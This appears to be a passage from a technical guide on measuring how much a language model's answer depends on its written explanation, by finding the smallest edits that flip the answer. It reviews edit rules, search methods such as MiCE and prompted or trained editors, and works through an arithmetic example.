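Recording how much an edit changes both the wording and the meaning helps show what the scorer is responding to. We would expect a scorer that uses the explanation to change its answer when a small change in wording greatly changes the meaning. If an edit flips the answer while barely changing the meaning, the scorer is probably reacting to the wording.

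### How far apart explanations normally are

A distance is hard to judge without a baseline, and the natural baseline is the distance between two explanations that the same model writes for the same answer to the same question.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, measured this with 200 factual questions and eight models, some of them the same model with its reasoning mode on or off. Each question came with a document that gave a false answer. In one version, the document arrived after the model's own answer was already in the conversation. In the other, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases involving obscure facts, the same model accepted the false answer in one version and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from the explanations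 and compared them using an embedding model.

| Explanations compared | Mean similarity | Distance (1 − similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, same answer | 0.817 | 0.183 |
| Same question, opposite answers | 0.784 | 0.216 |
| Different questions | 0.140 | 0.860 |

Explanations for opposite answers were almost as similar as explanations for the same answer. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assessed whether the amateur astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician. Both times it described him as a Japanese astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it partly accepted the claim in one explanation and rejected it in the other. The two explanations had a similarity of 0.916, higher than the average for explanations for the same answer.

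The embedding model may exaggerate this effect if it is insensitive to negation. Removing the phrases about sources may also have removed some of the real difference. But a measure based on shared sequences of words gave a similar result, with a slightly clearer gap between the two groups. GPT-4o was an exception, because its explanations differed noticeably when its answers did, with specific facts in one version and a statement of ignorance in the other. That result is based on 12 pairs, and for one model there were only three. The study also tested recall of facts rather than calculation, where a single number can decide the answer and the results may differ.

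The measured similarity also depends on which text we compare. For the three models that exposed their internal reasoning, the average similarity between texts for opposite answers was 0.709 for the internal reasoning and 0.787 for the explanations shown to users. Gemini accounted for most of this difference.

We can make the same comparison for a flip cost, using our own cost function. We sample perhaps 20 explanations for the question, keep those that lead to answer a, and compute the distance between each pair. Suppose a typical pair is 40 words apart and the flip cost is 3. The flip is much smaller than the model's ordinary variation, but most of those 40 words are rewording, while a search picked the 3 for their effect, so the gap doesn't show that the answer is fragile. A distance based on meaning gives a fairer comparison, because rewording adds little to it.

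### Rules for allowed edits

Cooper and colleagues find that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, over a trillion texts are within two token replacements of any given 50-token text. Nearly all are nonsense, such as a sentence with "the" replaced by "jazz". Others insert the rival answer. We therefore need rules about which edits are allowed.

Shukla and colleagues set out a strict set of rules for mathematical reasoning. Their paper is a plan for a study and has no experimental results yet, but it specifies the rules unusually precisely. They change one reasoning step at a time and accept the change only if it meets five conditions:

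1. The edit changes one chosen proposition and leaves the question, the other steps and the rest of that step alone. Whatever generates the edit doesn't see the original answer.
2. The normalised Levenshtein distance between the old step and the new one, in tokens, is at most 0.20. The edit adds no new premise or line of argument.
3. A separate check finds exactly one changed proposition, of the same kind as before, with the same entities and units. It creates no contradictions beyond the change itself and its direct implications.
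4. The new step is grammatical, makes sense where it stands, and doesn't state or hint at the expected new answer.
5. A program checks the edit if the claim is something it can calculate. Otherwise two validators that didn't write the edit must both accept it.

Changing 340 to 140 in "Venn lies at 340 metres" should be allowed. Changing the sentence to "Venn lies at 340 metres, but Tolby is higher" breaks several of the rules, and swapping the two villages' names changes two propositions.

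The limit of 0.20 is easier to meet in a long step. If each word is one token, changing one word in a five-word sentence gives exactly 0.20. In "Venn is higher", replacing any word gives 0.33 and adding "not" gives 0.25, so even sensible edits exceed the limit.

The rules also require the experimenter to record which way the answer should move before running the scorer, and to validate the edit before seeing the new answer. Otherwise the experimenter may be tempted to call an edit valid because it had the expected effect. If fewer than two edits of an explanation pass, the method gives no score, which could happen often. For planning, Shukla and colleagues assume that each edit has a 55 percent chance of passing, independently of the others. Under that assumption, three attempts will produce fewer than two valid edits 42.5 percent of the time. Five attempts reduce this to 13.1 percent.

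These rules need some adjustment for flip costs, because a search may score thousands of candidates, too many for two validators to read. A practical compromise is to run the automatic checks on every candidate and send only the lowest-cost flips to the validators, without telling them the scorer's answer. If they reject the lowest-cost flip, we move on to the next lowest.

If an explanation supports its answer in two independent places, changing only one may not flip the answer. The flip cost under a one-proposition rule is then infinite, even though changing both places would work. Reports should therefore always state the edit rules behind a flip cost.

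### What happens to the rest of the explanation

Suppose the village explanation has a third sentence: "So Venn is 130 metres higher." If we change 340 to 140 in the second sentence, the third no longer follows. We can leave the text after the edit unchanged, delete it, or let the model regenerate it.

Keeping the text after the edit fixed makes the edit as small as possible and adds no randomness. But the scorer may just read the answer from the last sentence, in which case a high flip cost would mean only that the last sentence outweighs the edited number. Cutting off the text after the edit removes that shortcut, but also removes any later reasoning that the answer depends on. Regenerating the text lets the model work out the consequences of the edit, perhaps writing "So Tolby is 70 metres higher", but also lets it notice and correct the change.

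Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, compare all three. They designed LIFT to find reasoning traces for training models to depend more on their own reasoning, and its scoring method can be used without the training. For each step, they retrieve a fact from a similar subject area that has little to do with the step, have the model rewrite it in the style of the original, and put it in the step's place. The model then writes the rest of the reasoning again. With c as the original chain of thought and c′ as the regenerated one, the score is

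s = log p(a | q, c) − log p(a | q, c′)

A score of 1 means the original answer a has become e (about 2.7) times less likely. The score for the whole chain is the average over all steps.

The score leaves out the rival answers, so it doesn't show whether an edit flips the answer. If the probability of a falls from 0.90 to 0.45, s is 0.69, but a may still be the most likely answer. If a starts at 0.48 with a close rival, a much smaller fall can flip the answer. To use the method to measure how much editing a flip takes, we also need to compute the answer margin after the edit.

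In the other two versions, Swaroop and colleagues either replace a step and keep all the later ones, or delete the step and everything after it. The table gives average scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, for models trained only to give correct answers.

| Model | Hold | Cut | Regenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.10 | 3.95 | 1.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 | 3.47 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 2.54 | 0.59 |

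Cutting has by far the largest effect, unsurprisingly, because it removes the most text. Swaroop and colleagues expect holding to give lower scores than regenerating, especially when the last step calculates the answer. Holding gave lower scores in seven of their nine combinations of model and test set. In one exception, Mistral-7B on another set of arithmetic problems, holding gave 2.05 and regenerating 1.04. The model may have recovered from the irrelevant fact by rewriting the later steps.

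One example from Swaroop and colleagues has a score near zero. The model was asked whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an energetic kind of dance music, at a funeral. Replacing any of the four reasoning steps left the probability of the answer unchanged to 11 digits, and Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began. But the question already included the facts that funerals are sombre and raves are energetic. The model could have taken these facts from the question when they were missing from its reasoning, so the score doesn't show whether it used the reasoning when it was intact.

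Each option also affects what the edit cost should include. If we hold the later text fixed, the cost is the distance between the two explanations. If we cut the later text and count every deleted word, an edit near the start has a higher cost than the same edit near the end. If we regenerate the later text, the model may rewrite hundreds of words after we change one. It seems best to count only the change we chose to make and to report separately how much text we removed or the model rewrote. Regenerated text also varies between samples, so each edit needs several continuations.

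For a first search, holding the later text fixed takes the least compute and is the most repeatable. We can then check the flips that needed the smallest edits by letting the model write what follows, as with forced answers.

### Two ways to state the problem

The flip cost is the solution to a constrained problem: minimise the cost, subject to the answer changing. *Weak Robust Compatibility Between Learning Algorithms and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Algorithms* (2024) states the same problem for ordinary classifiers. An alternative is to combine the two aims in one number and minimise that:

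shortfall(c′) + λ × cost(c, c′), where shortfall(c′) = max { 0, margin(c′) + δ }

The shortfall is how much further the answer margin has to fall before we count a flip, and δ is the safety margin against near-ties. λ sets how heavily edits are penalized. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) describe this form, a loss plus λ times a penalty, as the typical way to generate counterfactual explanations, and trace the use of distance as the penalty to Wachter and colleagues. Other papers, including *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), multiply the loss by λ instead, so a larger λ in those papers puts more weight on flipping the answer.

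The penalised form has practical advantages. The constrained problem has no solution if no allowed edit flips the answer, while the penalised one still returns an edit that goes part of the way. It also gives a search something to improve before it has found a flip. But its solution may not be a flip at all. Suppose edit X has shortfall 0 and cost 4, and edit Y has shortfall 1 and cost 1:

| λ | X: 0 + 4λ | Y: 1 + λ | Winner |
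|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | X |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Y |

At λ = 0.5, Y is the better choice even though it doesn't change the original answer. The two tie at λ = 1/3. If the unedited explanation has a shortfall of 2.4, changing nothing is best when λ is above 1.4.

With a finite set of edits, a small enough λ always selects the lowest-cost flip, if there is one. How small λ must be depends on the edits, so we can't know it before searching. If Y had a shortfall of 0.03, for example, λ would have to be below 0.01. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) puts λ on the shortfall instead, and reports that the large values needed to enforce a flip make the optimisation unstable, because good solutions then lie in a deep, narrow valley along the boundary between answers.

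Trying many values of λ doesn't fully solve the problem either. An edit Z with shortfall 0.5 and cost 3 beats Y only when λ is below 0.25, and beats X only when λ is above 0.5, so no value of λ selects it. Yet Z is the best of these edits for someone willing to change at most three words.

It is therefore better to use λ, if at all, as a tool for searching, and to report results by budget. For each budget, we give the lowest shortfall that any edit within it achieved:

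| Budget | Best edit | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.4 |
| 1 or 2 | Y | 1 |
| 3 | Z | 0.5 |
| 4 | X | 0 |

The flip cost is the first budget where the shortfall reaches 0, and the earlier rows show whether the margin fell gradually or all at once. For a set of questions, we can report the share of answers flipped by edits of up to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 words. An answer that doesn't flip within the largest budget should stay in the total as "above 16". Leaving it out, or recording it as 16 when computing the average, would make the answers look easier to flip than they are.

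## Searching for the cheapest edit

Once we have fixed the allowed edits and their costs, we still have to find the cheapest one that flips the answer. Suppose an explanation has n words, each word has v possible replacements, and we replace k words. There are C(n, k) ways to choose which words to replace and v^k ways to fill the gaps, so the number of edited texts is

C(n, k) × v^k

For an explanation of 12 words with 10 replacements each, this gives:

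| Words replaced | Choices of position | Ways to fill them | Edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| 2 | 66 | 100 | 6,600 |
| 3 | 220 | 1,000 | 220,000 |
| 4 | 495 | 10,000 | 4,950,000 |

Scoring all the one-word and two-word edits is easy here, but real explanations are longer. A 300-word explanation with 1,000 possible replacements for each word has 300,000 one-word edits and about 45 billion two-word edits. At 1,000 texts a second, scoring the one-word edits would take 5 minutes and scoring the two-word edits would take about 17 months.

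### What a search can establish

Exhaustive search tests candidate edits in order of cost, starting with the cheapest. If every replacement costs 1, it tries all the one-word edits, then all the two-word edits, and so on, stopping at the first edit that flips the answer. No cheaper edit can flip the answer, because the search has already tried them all.

The result is exact only for the candidates on the list. In the two-village example, suppose we may change only the heights. If every replacement for 340 is above 210 and every replacement for 210 is below 340, no single replacement makes Tolby higher. The search might find that changing 340 to 250 and 210 to 300 flips the answer, and report a flip cost of 2. But if the rules also allow changing 340 to 140, that edit alone is enough, and the true flip cost is 1.

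A search that isn't exhaustive gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest edit that flips the answer. If it finds a five-word edit that works, the smallest has at most five words. A search that misses smaller edits makes the answer look harder to flip than it is. If it finds no flip, we know only that this search failed. Combining methods can sometimes narrow the range. If exhaustive search shows that no edit of one or two words flips the answer, and a faster search over the same candidates finds a five-word edit that does, the smallest edit has three, four or five words.

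The simplest fast method is greedy search. We make the one-word change that lowers the answer margin most, keep it, and look for the best second change. In the 12-word example this means scoring 120 texts and then 110 more, instead of 6,720. The method can miss changes that work only together. If an explanation gives Venn's height twice, changing one figure may barely lower the margin, while changing both flips the answer. Greedy search may change some other word first and never try the pair. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the best few edits at each step instead of only one.

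### MiCE

MiCE, a method by Ross and colleagues, combines beam search with a trained editor. It edits a classifier's input rather than a model's explanation, and the classifiers of 2020 were far smaller than today's language models. But the same steps can be applied to explanations, and the results show how much the measured size of the edit needed to flip an answer can depend on the search.

MiCE uses two models. The predictor is the classifier under study, which stays frozen like our scorer. The editor is a version of T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text. Ross and colleagues first train the editor:

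1. Take a text and its label, such as a film review with the label "positive".
2. Find the tokens that most influence the predictor's score for that label. MiCE does this with gradients, which measure how fast the score changes when a token's internal representation changes slightly.
3. Mask the most influential tokens, up to a share chosen at random between 20 and 55 percent.
4. Put the label in front of the masked text and train the editor to restore the missing words.

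After this training, the editor tends to fill gaps with words that suit the label in front of them. The search then supplies a different label:

1. Choose a target label. Ross and colleagues used the predictor's second choice.
2. Mask the most influential tokens, put the target label in front, and have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways.
3. Run the predictor on the results. If one of them gets the target label, try masking less, and otherwise try masking more. This binary search has four levels and covers shares from 0 to 55 percent.
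4. If nothing has flipped the prediction, keep the three edits that came closest and edit those again, for up to three rounds in all.

The share masked roughly limits the size of the edit, so the binary search looks for the smallest share that still allows a flip. This works well only if masking more makes a flip more likely, which is plausible but not certain, because the editor's fillings are random samples and an unlucky batch can send the search in the wrong direction.

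The first round runs the predictor 60 times and each later round runs it 180 times, so one text can take 420 runs. Finding an edit took 15 seconds on average for film reviews of about 230 tokens.

The table shows how often MiCE flipped the prediction, followed by the average share of words it changed. Ross and colleagues also tested weaker versions of the editor.

| Editor | Film reviews | Newsgroup topics | Reading comprehension |
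|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100%, 17.3% | 99.2%, 26.1% | 91.5%, 33.1% |
| Trained with random masking | 100%, 25.7% | 96.8%, 37.8% | 79.9%, 44.0% |
| No training | 99.5%, 36.0% | 94.1%, 41.8% | not tested |

The predictor for each task is the same in every row, but the untrained editor changed twice as much of a film review as the full method did. Someone with only the untrained editor would have concluded that these predictions were about twice as hard to flip.

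Even the full MiCE method doesn't always find the smallest edit that flips a prediction. Ross and colleagues compared its edits with human rewrites of 76 film reviews that also flipped the predictor's answer. On average, the people changed 14.9 percent of the words and MiCE changed 17.9 percent, even though the people were asked only to reverse the opinion in the review, not to flip the predictor. MiCE changed only about 30 percent of the words that the people changed, so small edits in quite different places can flip the prediction for the same text.

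Ross and colleagues say that their search takes too much computation for them to find edits that are "minimal in a precise sense", meaning that no part of the edit would flip the prediction by itself. A pruning step gets closer to this. It undoes one change in the edit, scores the text again, and puts the change back only if the answer is no longer flipped. It repeats this until undoing any one remaining change would restore the original answer. For an edit that changes eight words, this takes at most 36 scorings, which is few compared with the search that found the edit. A completely different edit could still be smaller.

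Small edits that flip a prediction can also reveal what a model relies on. In a review full of praise, changing the rating from 7/10 to 4/10 alone made the prediction negative. Ross and colleagues examined the 902 film-review edits that changed at most 5 percent of the text and found that MiCE replaced numerical ratings much more often than expected from their frequency in the reviews.

To apply MiCE to a chain of thought, we would use the frozen scorer as the predictor and a rival answer as the target label. We would need an open-weight model to compute the gradients. An editor with "Tolby" as its target can fill a gap with "Tolby is higher", so we have to apply the rules on allowed edits before scoring its edits. Film reviews mostly don't have this problem.

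### Asking a model for the edit

A general-purpose language model can also write the edits, with no special training. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used prompted editing on explanations themselves. They worked with GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B, on six sets of questions that ranged from common sense and sarcasm to school mathematics. The models answered first and explained afterwards, in a few short steps. The editing test, which Dhaini and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Andreas Madsen and others, goes as follows:

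1. The model answers the question with its explanation as context.
2. The model receives an instruction to edit the explanation so that the answer becomes a particular alternative. The prompt adds: "Make as few edits as possible."
3. In a new session, the model answers the question with the edited explanation as context.

If the model now gives the intended alternative, the explanation counts as faithful, and otherwise as unfaithful.

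These edits often failed on mathematics. Dhaini and colleagues compared the editing test with a second faithfulness metric and counted the cases where the two disagreed, which gives a minimum number of failures. Among 250 problems from GSM8K, each model had at least 103 explanations that passed the second metric but failed the editing test. The edit therefore failed to produce the intended answer at least 41 percent of the time for every model, and at least 63 percent of the time for Mistral-7B.

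A failure can mean that the model ignored the edited explanation and worked out the answer from the question, or that it wrote a bad edit, perhaps by changing the last number and leaving the steps that lead to the old one. Dhaini and colleagues acknowledge that the test depends on the model's ability to write a valid edit. With only one edit per explanation, we can't tell which happened, so we learn almost nothing from a failure about the size of the smallest edit that would flip the answer. A success gives an upper bound on that size, but we have to measure the edit ourselves, because the test counts a one-word change and a complete rewrite equally.

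The two metrics gave opposite results about half the time, partly because of how Dhaini and colleagues set up the comparison. The second metric gives a score between 0 and 1, and they counted an explanation as faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for its dataset. A different cut-off would have changed the number of disagreements. The metrics also test different things, such as whether the explanation contains enough information to answer questions about it, so a high score on one is weak evidence of a high score on the other.

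Passing the editing test also poorly predicted how useful an explanation was. Dhaini and colleagues put explanations into prompts as worked examples and measured accuracy on new questions. Compared with random selection, choosing explanations that had passed raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on average, and choosing ones that had failed lowered it by 4.1. On the sarcasm questions, however, choosing explanations that had failed raised accuracy by 10.9 points.

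### Models that edit their own questions

Other studies have also asked models to edit the input, as MiCE does. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, rewrote the question so that its own answer would change to a given target, and then answered the rewritten version in a fresh context.

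In one example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. It then had to revise the problem so that the answer became 25. It changed the first 2 pounds of jelly beans to 3, which made the correct answer 22. When it tried to solve the revised problem, it answered 26.

The table gives results for the four larger models. The percentage before the comma is how often the rewrite produced the target answer. The number after it is the average edit distance for successful rewrites, divided by the length of the longer text.

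| Model | Decisions about people | Film reviews | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70B | 90%, 30% | 94%, 42% | 13%, 5% |
| Mistral Small, 24B | 84%, 14% | 98%, 48% | 0%, none |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 84%, 23% | 99%, 72% | 6%, 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 84%, 30% | 92%, 49% | 3%, 29% |

The small edit sizes on GSM8K are averages over the few rewrites that worked. They leave out all the problems where the model needed a larger or better edit and didn't find one, so they don't show that the answers were easy to flip.

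On decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, Mistral Small and the DeepSeek model succeeded equally often, but Mistral's edits were half the size. Either Mistral's answers are easier to flip, or Mistral is better at writing small edits. We can't tell which, because each model edited only its own inputs. To separate the two, we could give each scorer edits from several editors.

The wording of the request also affected the results. In a second version, the model first named the parts of the question that had led to its answer and then changed only those. With this version, Mistral Small's success rate on GSM8K rose from zero to over 70 percent, while the Llama model's success rate on the decisions about people fell from 90 to 47 percent. Someone who tried only one prompt could have drawn the opposite conclusion about which model can flip its own answers.

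Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also left the earlier conversation, including the target answer, in the context when the model answered its rewritten question. Gemma's success rate on GSM8K then rose from 6 to 85 percent. Most of those extra flips must come from the conversation, since the rewritten question on its own didn't produce them. The scorer's context should therefore never include the request for an edit.

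To measure flip costs, it is best to use a prompted editor to generate candidate edits. We can sample perhaps 50 edits of an explanation, using several prompts and several rival answers, and discard those that break the rules. We then compute the cost of each remaining edit, score the edited texts with the frozen scorer, and remove unnecessary changes from the cheapest edit that flips the answer. Asking the model to make few changes may help, but we shouldn't assume that it has done so.

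### Training an editor

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, trained a small model to edit reasoning. Their aim was to produce flawed reasoning for training other models to depend on what they write. The editor reads a question and a chain of thought and proposes changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries edits and becomes more likely to repeat those with a high reward:

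reward = validity + 0.1 × impact − 0.05 × length

Validity is 1 if a checking program accepts the original reasoning and rejects the edited version, and 0 otherwise. Impact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities before and after the edit. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Length is the length of the edit.

Some invented values show what the reward favours:

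| Edit | Validity | Impact | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks one step, answer doesn't move | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Breaks three steps, answer flips | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.15 |
| Flips the answer, reasoning still passes the check | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |

The editor gets most of its reward for breaking the logic, even if the answer stays the same. A short edit that flips the answer gets little reward if the checker finds nothing wrong with the new reasoning. In the two-village example, changing 340 to 140 throughout might be such an edit, because the new argument is consistent. So this reward suits the purpose of Akter and colleagues but doesn't direct the editor towards the flip with the lowest edit cost. To do that, we could give the large reward for an allowed edit that flips the answer, and subtract our own edit cost instead of the length. Choosing the weights would then involve the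 same trade-off as choosing λ.

The editor learned where to make its edits. In mathematics problems, Akter and colleagues found that 72 percent of the edits fell in the last 30 percent of the reasoning steps. In questions that require combining two documents, 65 percent of the changes to names affected the person or thing that connected the documents, compared with 35 percent for random edits. A search for the smallest edit that flips an answer could start in the same places, although an editor that mostly changes the last steps may miss small edits near the start that would flip it.

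Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, trained models to write smaller and more successful edits of their own inputs. The inputs were short texts in seven languages, and the task was to identify their topics. For each text, the model writes a set of candidate edits, and each candidate gets three scores:

- a flip score, which is 1 if the edit produces the target topic and 0 if not
- a margin score, which rewards a clear lead for the target topic after a flip, or a drop in the original topic's score if there was no flip
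- an edit score, which is 1 minus the Levenshtein distance divided by the length of the original.

A weighted sum of these measures determines how the candidates rank. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model on the best and worst candidates as a pair, making it more likely to write edits like the better one. If the model copied the original, the copy serves as the worse example.

To find out what each score contributed, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained Qwen3-8B again.

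| Score removed | Flips | Size of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Flip score | fell by about 12 percentage points | smaller |
| Margin score | fell, but by less | generally smaller |
| Edit score | rose in every language | much larger |

Without the edit score, nothing rewarded the model for keeping most of the text, and it flipped more predictions by rewriting more of it. An editor can therefore reach a high flip rate without searching for small changes. Wang and colleagues also saw this in a method that wrote each edit in English and then translated it. That method flipped more predictions than theirs, but the edit distance was often greater than the length of the original text.

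The full method avoided this problem. Its flip rates were about 13 percent higher than those from prompting, in relative terms, and its edited texts were on average slightly more similar to the originals. The gains varied by model. On one of the two sets of texts, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters went from flipping 81 percent of its own predictions to 85 percent, while Qwen3-4B went only from 61 to 63 percent.

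If a model edits text to flip its own answers, training it as an editor also changes the model that gives the answers. To measure how much editing a flip takes, we need to keep a copy with the original weights as the scorer. An editor trained on one scorer's outputs will also learn that scorer's weaknesses, and may find fewer flips for another scorer.

### Finding large keep edits

Searching for large keep edits is different because we want to change as much as possible without flipping the answer. Deletions are convenient because the length of the explanation limits how much we can remove. An exhaustive search would score every possible selection of sentences to keep, which means 1,024 selections for 10 sentences and over a billion for 30.

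Greedy deletion is much faster. It removes one sentence and scores what remains. If the original answer still scores highest, the method leaves the sentence out. Otherwise, it puts the sentence back. It repeats this with the other sentences until removing any one of those left would flip the answer. With 30 sentences, this takes at most 465 scorings.

The result can depend on the order of the deletions. Take the longer explanation from the two-village example:

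1. Tolby lies at 210 metres.
2. Venn lies at 340 metres.
3. So Venn is 130 metres higher.

Suppose the scorer answers Venn if the explanation contains both heights or the conclusion, and otherwise answers Tolby. If we delete from the beginning, we can remove both heights because the conclusion is still there, but then we have to stop, with 10 of the 16 words deleted. If we delete from the end, we remove the conclusion first and then have to keep both heights, so we stop after 6 words. The order of deletion alone determines whether we find that the answer survives losing 63 percent of the text or only 38 percent.

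Every step is correct in both orders. The explanation supports the answer in two ways, and the search removes whichever comes first in the order. We can reduce the problem by trying about 50 random orders and reporting the largest deletion and the range. We could also remove the sentence whose deletion leaves the highest margin at each step, but this can fail in the same way, because the sentence that matters least at first may be part of the shortest sufficient support.

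Any edit we find that keeps the answer gives a lower bound on the size of the largest such edit, so a weak search makes the answer look less resistant to this kind of editing than it is. A weak search for the smallest edit that flips the answer makes it look more resistant. Even when no single further deletion would keep the answer, deleting two sentences together may. If sentence 4 raises an objection and sentence 5 rebuts it, removing only the rebuttal might flip the scorer's decision, while removing both leaves it unchanged. Similarly, when we shrink a flipping edit by undoing one change at a time, we can miss changes that could be undone together.

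The question-only control should come before the search. If the scorer gives the original answer without an explanation, the largest deletion that keeps the answer is 100 percent for every explanation of that question, good or bad.

### Giving each model an equal search

When we compare two models, one may seem to need more edits to flip its answer only because we searched its possible edits less thoroughly. Suppose each model writes its own explanation, and exactly one single-word edit flips each answer. One explanation has 12 words and the other has 120, and each word has 10 possible replacements. If we score 120 different single-word edits of each explanation, chosen at random, we are certain to find the flip in the short one but have only a 10 percent chance in the long one. The second model will probably look more robust, although a single edit can flip either answer.

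Scoring the same number of candidates for each explanation is not always enough to compare models fairly. We can also run the search with a number of candidates proportional to the explanation's length and report both results. If the models' order differs between the two searches, the comparison depends on the search and we shouldn't rank them. We could instead have both models score the same explanations, which makes the candidates identical, but then they would no longer be responding to their own reasoning.

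The other settings should match as well:

- Use the same editors for every scorer. An editor related to one of the models may have an advantage with it, so it is better to use two or three unrelated editors and take the cheapest flip that any of them finds.
- Use only methods that every model allows. If one model provides gradients and another doesn't, searching with gradients gives the first a lower flip cost for reasons unrelated to its reasoning.
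- Spend the whole budget on every explanation. MiCE stops after the first round that produces a flip, which saves time but means that easy cases get less searching for a smaller edit.
- Apply the same safety margin δ and the same checks to every flip, since a longer search also finds more accidental ones.

When several models score the same explanation, we should test every edit that flips one model's answer on the other models too. This takes one extra scoring per model, and it may lower the upper bounds but can't raise them.

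To check whether the search tried enough candidate edits, we can record the fewest changed words that have flipped the answer after 100, 200, 400 and 800 candidates. Suppose the final figures for two models are 4 and 7 words. If neither figure has changed since 200 candidates, the difference is probably not due to the limit on candidates, though both searches could still be missing the same kind of edit. If the second model's figure went from 15 to 11 to 9 to 7, it was still falling when the search stopped, and that model may well be no harder to flip than the first.

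## A complete measurement on a short arithmetic problem

We now work through a whole measurement on one small problem. We invented the log-probabilities below to keep the arithmetic easy.

The question is "A box holds 3 rows of 4 pens. Someone removes 5. How many are left?" The model answers 7, after writing an explanation of 16 words:

> 3 rows of 4 pens make 12 pens. Removing 5 leaves 7. The answer is 7.

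We fix these settings before scoring any edits. The frozen scorer is the model that wrote the explanation. Its input is the question, the explanation and the answer prompt "Final answer:". We score 7 and 8 separately as forced answers, each followed by an end marker that is included in the score. To flip the answer, we may replace any number in the explanation with another whole number from 0 to 20, and each replacement counts as one edit. When looking for keep edits, we may also delete text. We count a flip only if the margin falls below −0.69, to rule out near-ties.

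### Changing the stated answer

| Explanation | log p(7) | log p(8) | Margin | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.05 | −4.05 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Last "7" changed to "8" | −2.30 | −0.16 | −2.14 | 1 |

With the original explanation, the margin is −0.05 − (−4.05) = 4.00. The model gives 7 a probability of 0.95 and 8 a probability of 0.02. After we change the last word, 7 has 0.10 and 8 has 0.85, so the answer flips from 7 to 8.

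The edited explanation still contains the correct calculation, including "Removing 5 leaves 7". Only its last word supports 8, so the scorer must have copied the stated answer instead of following the calculation. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) reports the same behavior in several small real models.

The flip cost is exactly 1, because the unedited explanation gives 7 and no edit can change less than one word. Dividing by the length of the original, as Ross and colleagues do, gives 1/16, or about 0.06. But the edit changes the answer line, so it hardly tests the reasoning above it. If the rules banned edits that state the new answer, as the strict rules for mathematical reasoning do, this flip wouldn't count.

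### Removing the answer line

To test the reasoning, we delete "The answer is 7." and start again with the remaining 12 words. The shorter text gets its own baseline, so the four deleted words don't count towards the size of later edits.

| Explanation | log p(7) | log p(8) | Margin | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the answer line | −0.11 | −3.51 | 3.40 | 0 |
| "12" changed to "13" | −0.22 | −2.12 | 1.90 | 1 |
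| "leaves 7" changed to "leaves 8" | −0.60 | −1.02 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Both changes | −1.90 | −0.30 | −1.60 | 2 |
| Question only | −0.36 | −3.00 | 2.64 | 12 |

Changing "12" to "13" lowers the margin by 1.50, but 7 is still well ahead. The scorer may be taking the answer from "leaves 7", which the edit left in place, or it may have worked out the answer from the question without using the 13. We can't determine which from the margin alone.

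The effect would look even smaller if we recorded only the probability of the original answer, as Swaroop and colleagues do. Log p(7) falls by just 0.11, because most of the change is in the probability of 8, which rises from 0.03 to 0.12.

Changing "leaves 7" to "leaves 8" lowers the margin by 2.98, about twice as much as changing "12", and leaves 7 about 1.5 times as probable as 8. "Removing 5 leaves 7" states the final answer, so deleting the formal answer line hasn't removed the answer from the explanation. The larger effect could come from this, or from the scorer relying more on the subtraction. A stricter test would also delete this sentence and edit only "3 rows of 4 pens make 12 pens."

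With both changes, the explanation reads "3 rows of 4 pens make 13 pens. Removing 5 leaves 8." The multiplication is wrong, but the subtraction now follows from it. The margin is −1.60, so 8 is about five times as probable as 7. The answer has flipped with 2 of the 12 words changed, a fraction of about 0.17.

The margin falls by 5.00 in total. If each change had the same effect in combination as alone, it would fall by 1.50 + 2.98 = 4.48. We might expect the extra 0.52 if the score depends on whether the steps fit together, since changing only one number leaves the subtraction wrong. If the scorer only copied the last number, the 13 would have no effect on the margin. In a real measurement, we would want to see this pattern across many problems before drawing conclusions from it, because a difference of 0.52 could come from the particular wording.

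### What the two-word flip establishes

Of the edits we scored, the smallest that flips the answer changes two words, so the minimum is at most two. The shorter explanation contains five numbers, each with 20 possible replacements, which makes 100 one-word edits. We have scored only two of them. One of the other 98 might flip the answer, perhaps to something other than 8. Since "leaves 8" brought the margin down to 0.42, "leaves 6" could plausibly bring it below zero. If we scored all 98 and checked every rival answer without finding a flip, the minimum would be exactly two under these rules.

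Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They had models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to change the models' own predictions. They define the ideal edit as the smallest one that changes the prediction, but say that the edits they measured need not be the smallest possible.

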